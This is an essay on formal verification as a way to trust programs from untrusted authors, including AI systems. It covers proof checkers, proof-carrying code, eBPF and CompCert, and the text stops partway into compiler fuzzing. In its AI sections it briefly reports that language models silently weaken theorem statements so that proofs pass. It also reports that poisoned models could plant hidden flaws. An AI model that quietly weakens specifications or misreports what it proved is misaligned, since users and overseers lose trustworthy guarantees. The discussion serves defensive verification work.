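# Shifting trust from code authors to specifications and proof checkers

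## The argument for trusting a proof instead of an author

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what it should. Alan Turing proved a small program correct as early as the late 1940s, as McCarthy recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). Most people who have worked on formal verification wanted to catch honest mistakes, but a proof can also change whom a user has to trust. People who run software ordinarily depend on whoever wrote, reviewed and tested it. If a machine can check a proof that the program is correct, the user may be able to accept the program from a stranger, a careless contractor or an AI system without having to trust any of them. This matters more in practice now that AI systems write code faster than people can read it.

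A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. A formal proof is an argument in a formal logic, from fixed axioms by fixed rules, in enough detail for a program to check every step. Programmers and mathematicians write formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. A proof assistant is a large program, and most of it only helps users find proofs. The proof checker is the small part that accepts or rejects them.

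Checking a proof takes no ingenuity. The checker tests whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and how the author came up with the line makes no difference. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician de Bruijn compared software that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but can choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who must digest whatever is taught. Finding a proof is harder than checking one, much as finding the factors of 1,111,111 takes far longer than confirming that 239 times 4,649 equals it. The gap is even wider for proofs, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists, whereas checking a finished proof always ends. The search can therefore use any method, including guesswork and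 language models, since a wrong guess only wastes time.

### The premises

The argument for ignoring the author needs four premises.

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The theorem, with the specification inside it, means what the user wants.
3. The machine model (the mathematical description of the processor, operating system or language on which the proof relies) fits the real machine.
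4. The binary, the compiled machine code that actually runs, is the program that the theorem is about.

If all four conditions hold, the running program has the property that the specification describes. None of them concerns the author's identity, skill or motives. Here, an untrusted author is a person or AI system whose code and proofs the user accepts only if they pass the check.

The conclusion covers only the stated property, and it assumes that the author did not contribute to the premises. If the author also writes the specification, supplies the checker, or compiles the binary, the user must trust the author again. Everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold, but that the proof does not establish, is usually called the trusted base. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, listed much the same things in 1989: the machine may fail, its manual may be inaccurate, the compiler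 or the verifier may have bugs, and the formal specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

Securing the checker and securing the specification are different kinds of work. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates them into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is formal, so a machine can answer it. Answering the second, "What theorem is it?", means comparing a formula with somebody's informal intention, which a person has to do. That person has to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on directly or indirectly, and the assumptions, but can skip the lemmas in between.

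Pollack noticed that even this reduced reading can mislead, because a person reads a formula on a screen, while the checker works on an internal representation that display software has to translate. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides this by tampering with how formulas are displayed. He thought that guarding against this seemed paranoid. The precaution seems more reasonable when the author is an AI agent with permission to edit every file in the project.

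### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a user wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification:

*For every list L, whenever a stands directly before b in sort(L), a ≤ b.*

Suppose the specification requires only that a routine return a sorted list, meaning that no neighbouring pair is out of order. An untrusted author sends back a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so the program meets the specification, and the proof takes one line. The checker is right to accept it. Even if the machine model is perfect and the binary is the program in the theorem, the premise that the specification captures what the user wanted is false, because it doesn't require the output to contain the numbers from the input.

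The repair is a further clause:

*Every value occurs in sort(L) exactly as often as it occurs in L.*

The new clause must specify how many times each value appears. If it only required the same values to appear in both lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The clause would not be enough on its own, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two clauses determine the output, because a list of numbers has only one arrangement in increasing order. Any two programs that satisfy both clauses therefore return the same output for every input, regardless of who wrote them or why.

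Programs that meet the same specification may still differ in everything it leaves out. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the sorted one also meets the specification, but with thirty numbers it would run on an ordinary computer for longer than the universe has existed. A user who cares about speed has to include it in the specification.

### Automath and LCF

The idea of relying entirely on a small checker has two origins, a few years apart. One is Automath, a language for writing mathematics together with a program to check it, which de Bruijn began working on around 1966. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes it as the first working theorem prover.

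Automath gives every expression a type, roughly as 3 has the type "natural number". A proof is an expression too, and its type is "proof of" some statement. De Bruijn illustrated this with a theorem stating that q(x) < 5 for any real number x with p(x) > 3. To apply it to the number a + b, the author supplies the expression a + b and a reference to an earlier proof that p(a + b) > 3. The machine confirms that a + b is a real number and that the reference leads to a proof of the right statement. It then accepts the combination as a proof that q(a + b) < 5. It doesn't have to search for anything. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting used Automath to check the whole of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis, and the length of the formal version grew only in proportion to the length of the original. The checking was always fast enough, but memory was a problem.

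Since Automath proofs are complete objects, anybody can recheck them with other software. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later gave the name "de Bruijn criterion" to the requirement that a small independent program be able to check the proofs a system produces. Paulson describes its appeal to a sceptic, who can write their own checker and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic.

Robin Milner's first proof checker, LCF, built at Stanford in 1972, stored whole proofs, which filled the machine's memory. For its successor at Edinburgh, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the steps. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room. With the steps gone, the new system needed some other way to prevent a faulty program from labelling an unproved statement a theorem.

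Milner's answer was a protected data type. Any code can hold a value of type "theorem" and pass it around, but only a handful of operations, the inference rules of the logic, can create one. He and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, whose type rules enforce this restriction. Users can then write search procedures of any complexity, called tactics, without risking soundness. A tactic with a bug may fail or run forever, but any theorem it returns was made by the inference rules. The preface to the 1979 LCF book states the guarantee as "all values of type thm must be theorems" (quoted in Paulson 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*).

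An Automath-style system produces a proof that a sceptic can recheck. A pure LCF-style system leaves no such record, so the sceptic must trust the protected core that ran. In both, the code that searches for a proof does not decide whether the result is accepted, and an error in the code that does decide is fatal. Gordon relates that HOL, a descendant of LCF, had rules for making definitions that looked obviously correct until two users noticed that the rules could introduce contradictions.

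How much such an error matters depends on who is sending the proofs. McCarthy expected that bugs would seldom make a verifier accept a bad proof, which is reasonable if the author is honest and a false acceptance can happen only by accident. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* assumes the recipient distrusts the provider, and it treats a checker bug as a potential security hole. An AI system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes is closer to a hostile provider, even if it has no bad intentions, because it is searching for anything the checker will accept. In 2026, Lean's proof checker turned out to have soundness bugs, which are errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

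### Code written by AI

For decades the argument had little practical effect because proofs cost too much. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than verification. He predicted in December 2025 that AI would make verification the cheaper option and bring it into the mainstream. He thinks language models suit the task because their fabrications do no harm when the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

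A few months later, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) described such a loop at work. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about four days, with occasional hints in plain English from an expert whose own comparable proof had taken months. The essay also warns that language models sometimes weaken the statement of a theorem, without mentioning it, to make the proof easier. This warning matters more for the argument than the speed does, because no checker can catch the change: the weaker theorem is true and its proof is valid. The problem is the same as in the empty-list example, except that here the author has edited the specification. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification in any case, and considers that progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

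Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, made the fullest case in February 2026. Where Kleppmann has mistakes in mind, de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, adds malice. Someone who poisons a model's training data, or breaks into the service that delivers its output, could plant subtle flaws in every program the model touches. Reviewers cannot reliably spot a flaw that somebody designed to escape them, and an attacker can study the test suite and work around it. He gives the example of an AI that rewrites an encryption library and leaves in one branch whose timing varies with the secret key. Every test passes. A proof that running time does not depend on the key cannot go through. (The specification has to demand this, of course, and the machine model has to include timing.)

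His remedy is to trust only a proof checker of a few thousand lines, with independent versions in other languages as a cross-check. The AI, the automated search and the human guidance all stay outside the trusted base. He adds that the checker must be open source and under no single vendor's control, because a company that sells both the AI and the verifier has a conflict of interest. If a vendor's model writes the code and the same vendor's closed checker approves it, the user is still trusting the author.

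As Lean's chief architect, de Moura has a stake in the matter, though he writes that the mission will have succeeded even if something better replaces Lean. Lean does allow the kind of independence he asks for. In an October interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, he said that users can export Lean proofs to other checkers, two of which are verified.

De Moura's claim in the essay that "a proof cannot be gamed" is right for a fixed specification, but it goes too far when AI helps write the specification, as he suggests it should. In his proposal, the user and the AI first write the specification as a slow and obviously correct program. The AI then writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. His own example, still in progress, is a compression library. The method is good, and it gives the user a program to read instead of a formula, but it protects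 against a bad author only if the user reads that program.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is not to deploy the most powerful neural networks at all. People would write specifications, the networks would convert what they have learned into ordinary code with proofs attached, and people would run that code instead. He says that code with a proof is hard to find but easy to recognise, since 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. He reports that AI systems given only a specification produced code with an accepted proof in 82 percent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

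Those rates are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Lean, which uses a small checker to check each proof, came last of the three. Dafny passes its proof obligations to a large automatic solver, so anyone who accepts the verdict is trusting that solver. Tegmark hopes that as a network becomes more intelligent, a larger share of its knowledge can be turned into verified code, but he calls this a conjecture.

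### The objections of 1979 and 1988

Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody looks at AI-generated code. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought that unread proofs could convince no one. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have heard the proof, refereed it, restated it in their own terms and used the result elsewhere, not because a chain of formal steps exists. This process exposes errors, as when Percy Heawood found the flaw in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture after eleven years. They thought no one would do this for the verification of a program, which is enormously long and has no ideas in it, so people must believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all."

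Pollack accepts this account of mathematicians but rejects the conclusion, arguing that the community can scrutinize the checker instead. A checker is short enough to read, many people use the same one, and anyone who doubts it can run the proof through another. Belief in the theorem becomes indirect, but it still rests on human understanding. This reply seems right, and it explains why the checker's size matters so much. But a community that scrutinizes only the checker loses a benefit of reading proofs. Paulson points out that a readable proof can expose a wrong definition, because the steps do not go where the reader expects. Anyone who had glanced at the one-line proof for the sorting routine would have seen the problem.

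De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a programmer who fed a real program to an automatic verifier would never see the message "VERIFIED", since every complex human artifact is imperfect. They were wrong, and Kleppmann lists a verified operating-system kernel, C compiler and cryptographic protocol stack. A note published with *Letter to the Editor*, a 1979 reply in the same journal, says the paper makes excellent observations but leaves readers to choose between engineering with no verification and a view of verification that only the naive held. Lipton still hears such complaints, and took the title of *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) from one.

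Their remarks about specifications hold up much better. What people want from a program starts out informal, so turning it into a formal specification is also an informal step, which no proof covers. The specifications of working systems are often about as long as the systems, and they change daily. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. For some useful programs, nobody knows how to write a specification. Their example is a program that plans chemical syntheses, which can only be tested by whether it finds a synthesis. AI proofs make constant change much less of a problem, since a machine can redo the proof overnight. But they don't help anyone decide what the payroll should be, and Tegmark's proposal works only where there is a specification to prove.

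De Millo and colleagues made a less famous point in the same paper, that a proof that a program matches its specification has value only if the program and the specification have independent origins. They were worried about programmers who adjust each to fit the other during development. That worry applies even more clearly to an AI agent that writes the code, specification and proof in one session and may change any of the three when it gets stuck.

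The philosopher Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, objected on other grounds. He argued that deduction applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but that a program in a computer is a physical cause of physical events, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical thing will behave. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) that the goal had never been an absolute guarantee and that Fetzer was attacking a parody. Fetzer responded in print that C. A. R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the most prominent figures in the field, had written as though that was the goal. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification,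 which applies to real machines and is never conclusive.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a shorter refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program meets a trivially true specification on any hardware. This shows little more than that verification is possible, since the user learns nothing about the program from such a specification.

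Once the premises are written out, little disagreement remains. Fetzer is right that a proof cannot show that a machine model fits the machine, or that the binary on the disk is the one in the theorem. Those claims need testing, measurement and records. De Bruijn, a strong advocate of machine-checked proofs, took the same view of a computer search that reports 24,103 solutions. He accepted that the search establishes at most that if the abstract program yields 24,103 when run on an abstract machine, then there are 24,103 solutions.

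McCarthy illustrated the limits of proof with a program that clears aircraft to land. Whether the program issues the right clearance for each combination of inputs is a purely mathematical question, but whether the aircraft land safely depends on the sensors, the radio and the pilots. Safe landing can also be the subject of a proof, but only within a theory of pilots and aircraft that somebody has to test. He granted that machines sometimes fail, but added that users would be much better off if that were the usual reason programs went wrong.

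## Proof-carrying code and the packet filters of 1996

An operating system's kernel, its core, can read and overwrite anything in the computer's memory, so running a stranger's code there is dangerous. But some code runs much faster in the kernel, such as a packet filter, a small routine that looks at each packet arriving from the network and decides whether to deliver it to a particular application. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) showed how an operating system could run packet filters from an unknown source inside its kernel with no safety checks while they run. In their method, which they called proof-carrying code, the supplier sends machine code together with a formal proof that it is safe, and the host checks the proof once, before loading the code.

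A digital signature would probably have been quicker to check, but it only identifies the supplier. Necula and Lee point out that a supplier can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

### From machine code to a formula

The host first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a precondition, which lists what the host guarantees when it calls the code, and the rules of logic and arithmetic that proofs may use. It also contains a verification-condition generator, a procedure that turns machine code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code is safe. The supplier runs the generator, finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code. The host then runs the generator on the code it has received and checks that the attached proof proves the resulting formula.

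Necula and Lee defined safety with an abstract machine, a simplified description of the DEC Alpha processor they were using. Before each load from an address a, the abstract machine checks that a is readable, written rd(a). Before each store, it checks that a is writable, written wr(a). If a check fails, the machine has no next step and stops. A program is safe if it never fails a check. The real Alpha makes no such checks, but a program that would pass all of them behaves the same without them.

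Their worked example is an operating system that keeps a table with one entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A process can supply code to work on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The host promises to put the address of the tag in register r0, which gives this precondition:

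*r0 is a valid 64-bit value; rd(r0); rd(r0 + 8); and if the word at r0 is not 0, then wr(r0 + 8).*

A supplier sends a program that adds one to the data word if the tag allows it:

1. r1 := r0 + 8
2. r0 := the word at r0 + 8
3. r2 := the word at r1 − 8
4. r0 := r0 + 1
5. if r2 = 0, go to line 7
6. the word at r1 := r0
7. return

The generator works backwards from the end, building up what must be true for the rest of the program to be safe. The return requires nothing. The store in line 6 requires wr(r1), and the branch in line 5 reduces this to "if r2 is not 0, then wr(r1)". Line 4 changes only r0, which does not appear in the formula. The load in line 3 adds rd(r1 − 8) and replaces r2 with the loaded word, and the load in line 2 adds rd(r0 + 8). Since line 1 sets r1 to r0 + 8, the generator finally substitutes r0 + 8 for r1:

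*rd(r0 + 8); rd(r0 + 8 − 8); and if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0, then wr(r0 + 8).*

The supplier must prove that this follows from the precondition, whatever r0 and the memory contain. The only real step is showing that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Sums on a 64-bit processor wrap around, so this holds only for numbers that fit in a register, which is why the precondition includes that clause. Necula and Lee's software found the proof automatically, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds.

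The proof checker for the 1996 packet filters is about five pages of C. As in Automath, checking a proof means checking the type of an expression. A host's operator who distrusts the published checker can write another.

### Why tampering is harmless

Suppose an attacker intercepts the program and deletes the branch in line 5, so that the program always overwrites the data word. The host's generator then produces a formula in which wr(r0 + 8) is unconditional. The old proof doesn't prove that formula, and the attacker can't find a proof that does, because the precondition doesn't make the word writable when the tag is zero. If the attacker alters the proof instead, the result is either invalid or a proof of some other formula.

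The attacker could also change line 4 to add two instead of one. The formula stays the same, so the host accepts the program. This is safe because the altered program reads and writes the same addresses as the original. Necula and Lee conclude that the host will either detect an alteration or not be harmed by it.

The policy does not protect the process that needed one added to its data. An attacker could likewise replace a packet filter with one that rejects every packet, because the policy for filters places no condition on the answer. The same gap allowed the sorting routine to return an empty list. It matters less here because the policy exists to protect the host, and a useless filter does the host no damage.

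Proof-carrying code prevents two ways a user could end up trusting the author again. The host writes the policy, so the supplier cannot weaken it. The host also derives the formula to be proved from the bytes it is about to run, so the proof cannot be about a different program, and the host does not have to trust the supplier's compiler. The host still depends on the abstract machine matching a real Alpha. Necula and Lee left the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of that machine, partly because a complete description would be hard to trust. A filter that leaked information through its timing would therefore satisfy the policy.

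### The four filters

In the main experiment, the policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch memory, and to write only to the scratch memory. The filter also had to leave certain registers unchanged and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, using optimizations that a compiler would have had difficulty finding.

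| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Internet Protocol (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP packets and address queries (ARP) between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets (used for most connections) to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee admit was a toy. When the prover couldn't complete a proof, the programmer had to add facts about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is at least 0.

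They timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared them with equivalent filters protected in other ways. The standard method was the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), in which the operating system interprets a filter written in a simple language and checks its memory accesses. BPF filters were about ten times slower than the proof-carrying ones. Filters in Modula-3, a language whose compiler inserts safety checks, were also slower. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25 percent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which adds checks to the machine code.

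The 25 percent figure is the most informative of these, because Necula and Lee added the run-time checks to the same hand-written code. The gap with BPF also reflects the overhead of interpretation, and the gap with Modula-3 also reflects hand-tuning. If anything, the comparison favored fault isolation, since the fault-isolated filters could read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block around the packet.

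Checking a proof takes time at the start, so a proof-carrying filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. The proof-carrying TCP filter had taken less total time than the BPF version after 1,200 packets, than the Modula-3 version after 10,500 and than the fault-isolated version after 28,000. The network carried an average of 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only 28 seconds.

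None of the four filters contained a loop. For a program with loops, the supplier must find a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Necula and Lee's software could not find invariants, so they wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, which ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version in C. They considered invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. A supplier who cannot complete a proof can instead insert a run-time check at the difficult point and prove the slower program safe.

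### An unsound rule in the trusted code

The five pages of C were only part of the trusted base. If the generator produces the wrong formula, a valid proof of that formula does not show that the code is safe. The 1996 generator needed only a few rules for each kind of instruction, but proof-carrying code for Java required far more. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, objected that the generator from the company Cedilla Systems was 23,000 lines of C and that a machine-checked proof of its correctness would be daunting. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, counted about 26,000 trusted lines in the company's system, Special J, of which the basic proof checker accounted for only 1,400.

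Another 700 lines were rules about types, which the checker accepted as axioms. These rules save much work. One such rule might be that if x is the address of a pair, the first item is at x and the second at x + 1. According to Appel, the designers of such systems proved their rules sound by hand, and the published proofs sometimes covered only a simplified version of the type system.

One of Special J's rules was wrong. In his Yale thesis defence, *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, League (2002) called the error a major security hole and reported that nobody had detected it for more than three years. Wu and colleagues also cite the discovery.

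The rule concerned method calls. A Java object contains a pointer to a table of its methods. To run x.toString(), the compiled code gets the address of toString from x's table and calls that address with x as the argument. League (2003) explained in *Typed compilation of objects* that the object passed to the method must belong to the same class as the object whose table supplied the method. Special J's types did not enforce this, so a program could get the method from x and pass it a different object, y.

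In League's example, x has a field containing the address of an array, and its toString method writes the number 42 into that array. The object y has an ordinary integer in the same position. When the program passes y to x's method, the method treats the integer as an address and writes to memory there. The supplier chooses the integer, and can therefore choose where the method writes.

A Java compiler always passes the object from which it took the method, so honestly compiled programs would never have revealed the fault. Only someone writing machine code to exploit the fault would have passed a different object, and proof-carrying code is supposed to make it safe to run code from such a supplier.

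### Appel's foundational version

Appel proposed to remove both the condition generator and the typing rules from the trusted base. In foundational proof-carrying code, the host's policy describes the processor directly in higher-order logic, which is expressive enough for most of modern mathematics. The policy defines each instruction as a relation between the registers and memory before and after it runs. The definition of a load requires the address to be readable. If it isn't, no later state satisfies the definition, so the machine has no next step. A program is safe if, wherever the host loads it in memory, every state it can reach has a next step. Instructions that the description omits count as illegal, so an omission can inconvenience a supplier without endangering the host.

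The typing rules then become theorems that the supplier has to prove. Appel treats a type as a set of values, where a value is an address together with the memory it points into. From the definition of a pair, he can prove the rule for finding its items at x and x + 1. A false rule like the one in Special J would have no proof. The supplier can also invent a new type system and send its justification with the program, so the host does not have to choose one programming language in advance.

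This reduced the trusted base from about 26,000 lines to 2,668. The checker took 803 lines of C, and the rest was definitions and axioms. More than half of the total, 1,465 lines, described the instructions of the SPARC processor, while the definition of safety took 105. By comparison, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* puts the trusted base of ordinary Java systems at 50,000 to 200,000 lines. The paper also explains that 428 of the 803 lines of C were a parser, included so that people could review the definitions as text. In the checker's internal format, the definitions filled 22,270 entries, which nobody could have read and trusted.

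The smaller trusted base made the proofs enormous, sometimes 1,000 times the size of the program. Special J had shrunk its proofs by having the supplier send hints that the host used to search for the proof. This reduced them to about an eighth of the size of the machine code, not counting the Java files that accompanied them. Wu and colleagues found a way to combine small proofs with rules that the host does not have to take on trust. The supplier sends a type-checking program made up of rules, with a proof that each rule is sound. The host checks those proofs once and then runs the rules on the machine code. In their toy example, a program counts as safe if its result is an even number. Once the supplier has proved that the sum of two even numbers is even, the host can apply that rule to every addition without another proof. This method added 366 lines to the trusted base.

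A complete system took years to build. Wu's *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2005) described the first one to go from source code to checked machine code. It compiled the core of the language ML, and its soundness proof was still "nearly complete". Princeton University's project page, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, gives 2010 as the date of the paper that described how all the pieces fit together.

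### Why it did not spread

The main reason is probably that somebody has to produce the proofs, a problem Necula and Lee had identified at the start. Anything beyond simple filters needed loop invariants or other human help. A compiler could generate proofs of type safety automatically, but Java already offered much of that protection without them. *Proof-Carrying Code*, a textbook chapter, counts the code verifiers of Java and Microsoft's .NET as limited forms of the same idea, since they rely on type declarations in the untrusted code. In that sense the idea did spread, but with a larger trusted base and a much less flexible policy. For most other software, users kept relying on signatures. Wu gives the example of Windows updates, where a signature shows that the update came from Microsoft but doesn't guarantee anything about what it does.

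Linux, by contrast, runs strangers' code in its kernel without requiring the supplier to send a proof. It extended the BPF language into eBPF, which people now use for networking, tracing and security. A component of the operating system, the eBPF verifier, analyses each eBPF program and decides whether it is safe, so the hard reasoning happens inside the trusted base. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that the verifier has become a liability. Its complexity has led to well-known vulnerabilities, and developers get around its restrictions by adding helper functions that also bypass its safety guarantees.

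### Proofs for eBPF

The verifier also rejects some safe programs, because it tracks only approximate information about each value. In one example, a register can contain only 0 or −134, and one path runs only if the value is negative and also equals −136. That path can never run, but the verifier's approximations allow −136, so it analyses the path, finds an error there and rejects the program.

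Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed that in such cases the verifier should request a proof. It would record the exact calculations along the path and send the resulting condition to a program outside the operating-system kernel, where an automatic solver would look for a proof. The operating system would then check the result. In the example, the solver returned a 715-step proof that no value could reach the path. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, but none of that code has to be trusted, because a checker of about 5,000 lines verifies the proof.

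Sun developed the design, the *eBPF Certificate Framework*, with Zhendong Su. In their tests, 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected passed with the help of proofs. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, thousands of times the size of anything in the 1996 experiment, and the checker processed it in under about three seconds.

The proposal would let Linux accept more programs but would not make the verifier easier to trust, because the whole verifier stays in the trusted base, along with the new checker and the code that writes the conditions. Appel's objection to the trusted condition generator therefore applies too. *VEP* (2025) is closer to the original design. Programmers annotate their code for verification, a compiler carries the annotations into the eBPF program, and a small checker uses them to check the result. *Keel* (2026) addresses the checker's reliability with a verified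 proof checker that runs inside the operating-system kernel.

### Proofs from language models

Language models may remove the difficulty of producing proofs, a long-standing obstacle. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that one of the researchers behind Claude's compiler proof had earlier tried to write it by hand but set it aside because of its complexity and a lack of time.

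Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, had already proposed proof-carrying code completions, in which AI coding assistants supply proofs with the code they suggest. The company running the model takes the place of the untrusted supplier, and the programmer takes the place of the host. A programmer using an ordinary assistant has to trust the company to run a well-trained model and not to tamper with its output. A proof of safety would remove the need for that trust, but only for the chosen property.

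The programmer picks a safety property from a list, such as that no file path may contain "..". This becomes a precondition on the functions that can access files, and the model has to write code in Dafny that provably satisfies it. If Dafny's verifier rejects the code, the error messages go back to the model, which gets up to five attempts.

Kamran and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on one task, adding a file name to the path of a documents folder. Without the system, GPT-4 wrote a Python function that would accept "../../etc/passwd", which leads out of the folder to a system file. With the system, it wrote a Dafny function that passed on the first attempt, for about 11 cents. One success with a simple function shows that the arrangement can work, but not how often it would. The researchers also wrote the preconditions by hand, and the programmer has to trust Dafny's verifier, which is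 much larger than Necula and Lee's checker.

GPT-4 satisfied the property by giving its own function preconditions that require callers to supply an acceptable file name. This is legitimate, but it makes cheating possible. If a function's preconditions contradict each other, no code can call it, and Dafny will accept any code inside it. The researchers tested for this by inserting a false statement into the function, which Dafny would accept only if the preconditions were contradictory. Necula and Lee did not need such a test for their suppliers' code, because only the host could write the precondition.

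## CompCert and three distributed systems under outside testing

Proof-carrying code needs a new proof for every program, whereas a compiler needs only one large proof of correctness. After that, anything a user proves about a program's source code also holds for the machine code the compiler produces. Without such a proof, a compiler bug can give the machine code errors that were proved absent from the source. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and proved correct in Rocq, was the first realistic compiler with such a proof. Outsiders then spent years trying to break it, and in 2017 another group tried to break three distributed systems that had also been proved correct. The bugs they found are evidence of where errors remain when a proof is valid.

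### What CompCert's theorem covers

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, proved roughly this:

*If the compiler turns a source program S into assembly code C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then every observable behaviour of C is one that S allows.*

Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether and how it stops. CompCert's *Context and motivations* explicitly excludes running time and memory use. The word "allows" is there because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression.

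Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for operations after which anything may happen, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem must exclude programs with undefined behaviour because optimizers can change what they do. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then continues where the source program would have failed. The user therefore needs separate evidence that the source has no undefined behaviour.

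Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, much as the routine that returned an empty list satisfied its specification. He relied on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

The 2009 version of CompCert translated C to assembly code for the PowerPC processor through eight intermediate languages, with a proof for each pass. A typical proof shows that every step of the program before the pass corresponds to steps with the same inputs and outputs after it. For one difficult task, deciding which values share a processor register, Leroy used unproven code to propose an assignment and a small proven checker to confirm that no two values needed at the same time are in the same place. If the check fails, compilation stops. Development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, three-quarters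 of them proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12 percent slower than those from GCC, a standard C compiler, at its second optimization level.

The proof did not cover the first and last steps of compilation. Unproven code parsed the C text, checked its types and simplified it into the form the theorem is about. Unproven code also printed the assembly instructions as text, which the system's own assembler and linker turned into a binary. The trusted base also included Rocq, the tools that turned the Rocq code into a running compiler, and the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly. Leroy worried least about Rocq and thought the definitions were perhaps the most delicate part, since they have to agree with the language standards and with common programming practice.

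### Random programs against 11 compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. This is a form of fuzzing, or testing software with many automatically generated inputs. Testers have since fuzzed lean-zip, a compression library that AI wrote and proved.

Yang and colleagues compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results, because nobody knows in advance what a random program should print. Every program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, and if one compiler's version prints a different checksum from the rest, that compiler is probably at fault. This method would fail if most compilers made the same mistake, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

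The comparison works only if the C standard permits a single answer. The standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from avoiding them. As it generates a program, Csmith tracks what each pointer may point to and wraps arithmetic that might overflow in protective functions.

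In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Of the 79 bugs in GCC, 49 were in the middle stages, which optimize the program before the compiler adapts it to a particular processor. In LLVM, the other large open-source compiler, 75 of the 202 bugs were in the middle stages.

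Testing of CompCert used about six years of processor time. The first silent error it found involved the expression −1 <= (1 && x), which should always evaluate to 1 because the right-hand side can only be 0 or 1. The compiled code returned 0. This error and five like it were in the unproven code that prepares a program for the proven passes.

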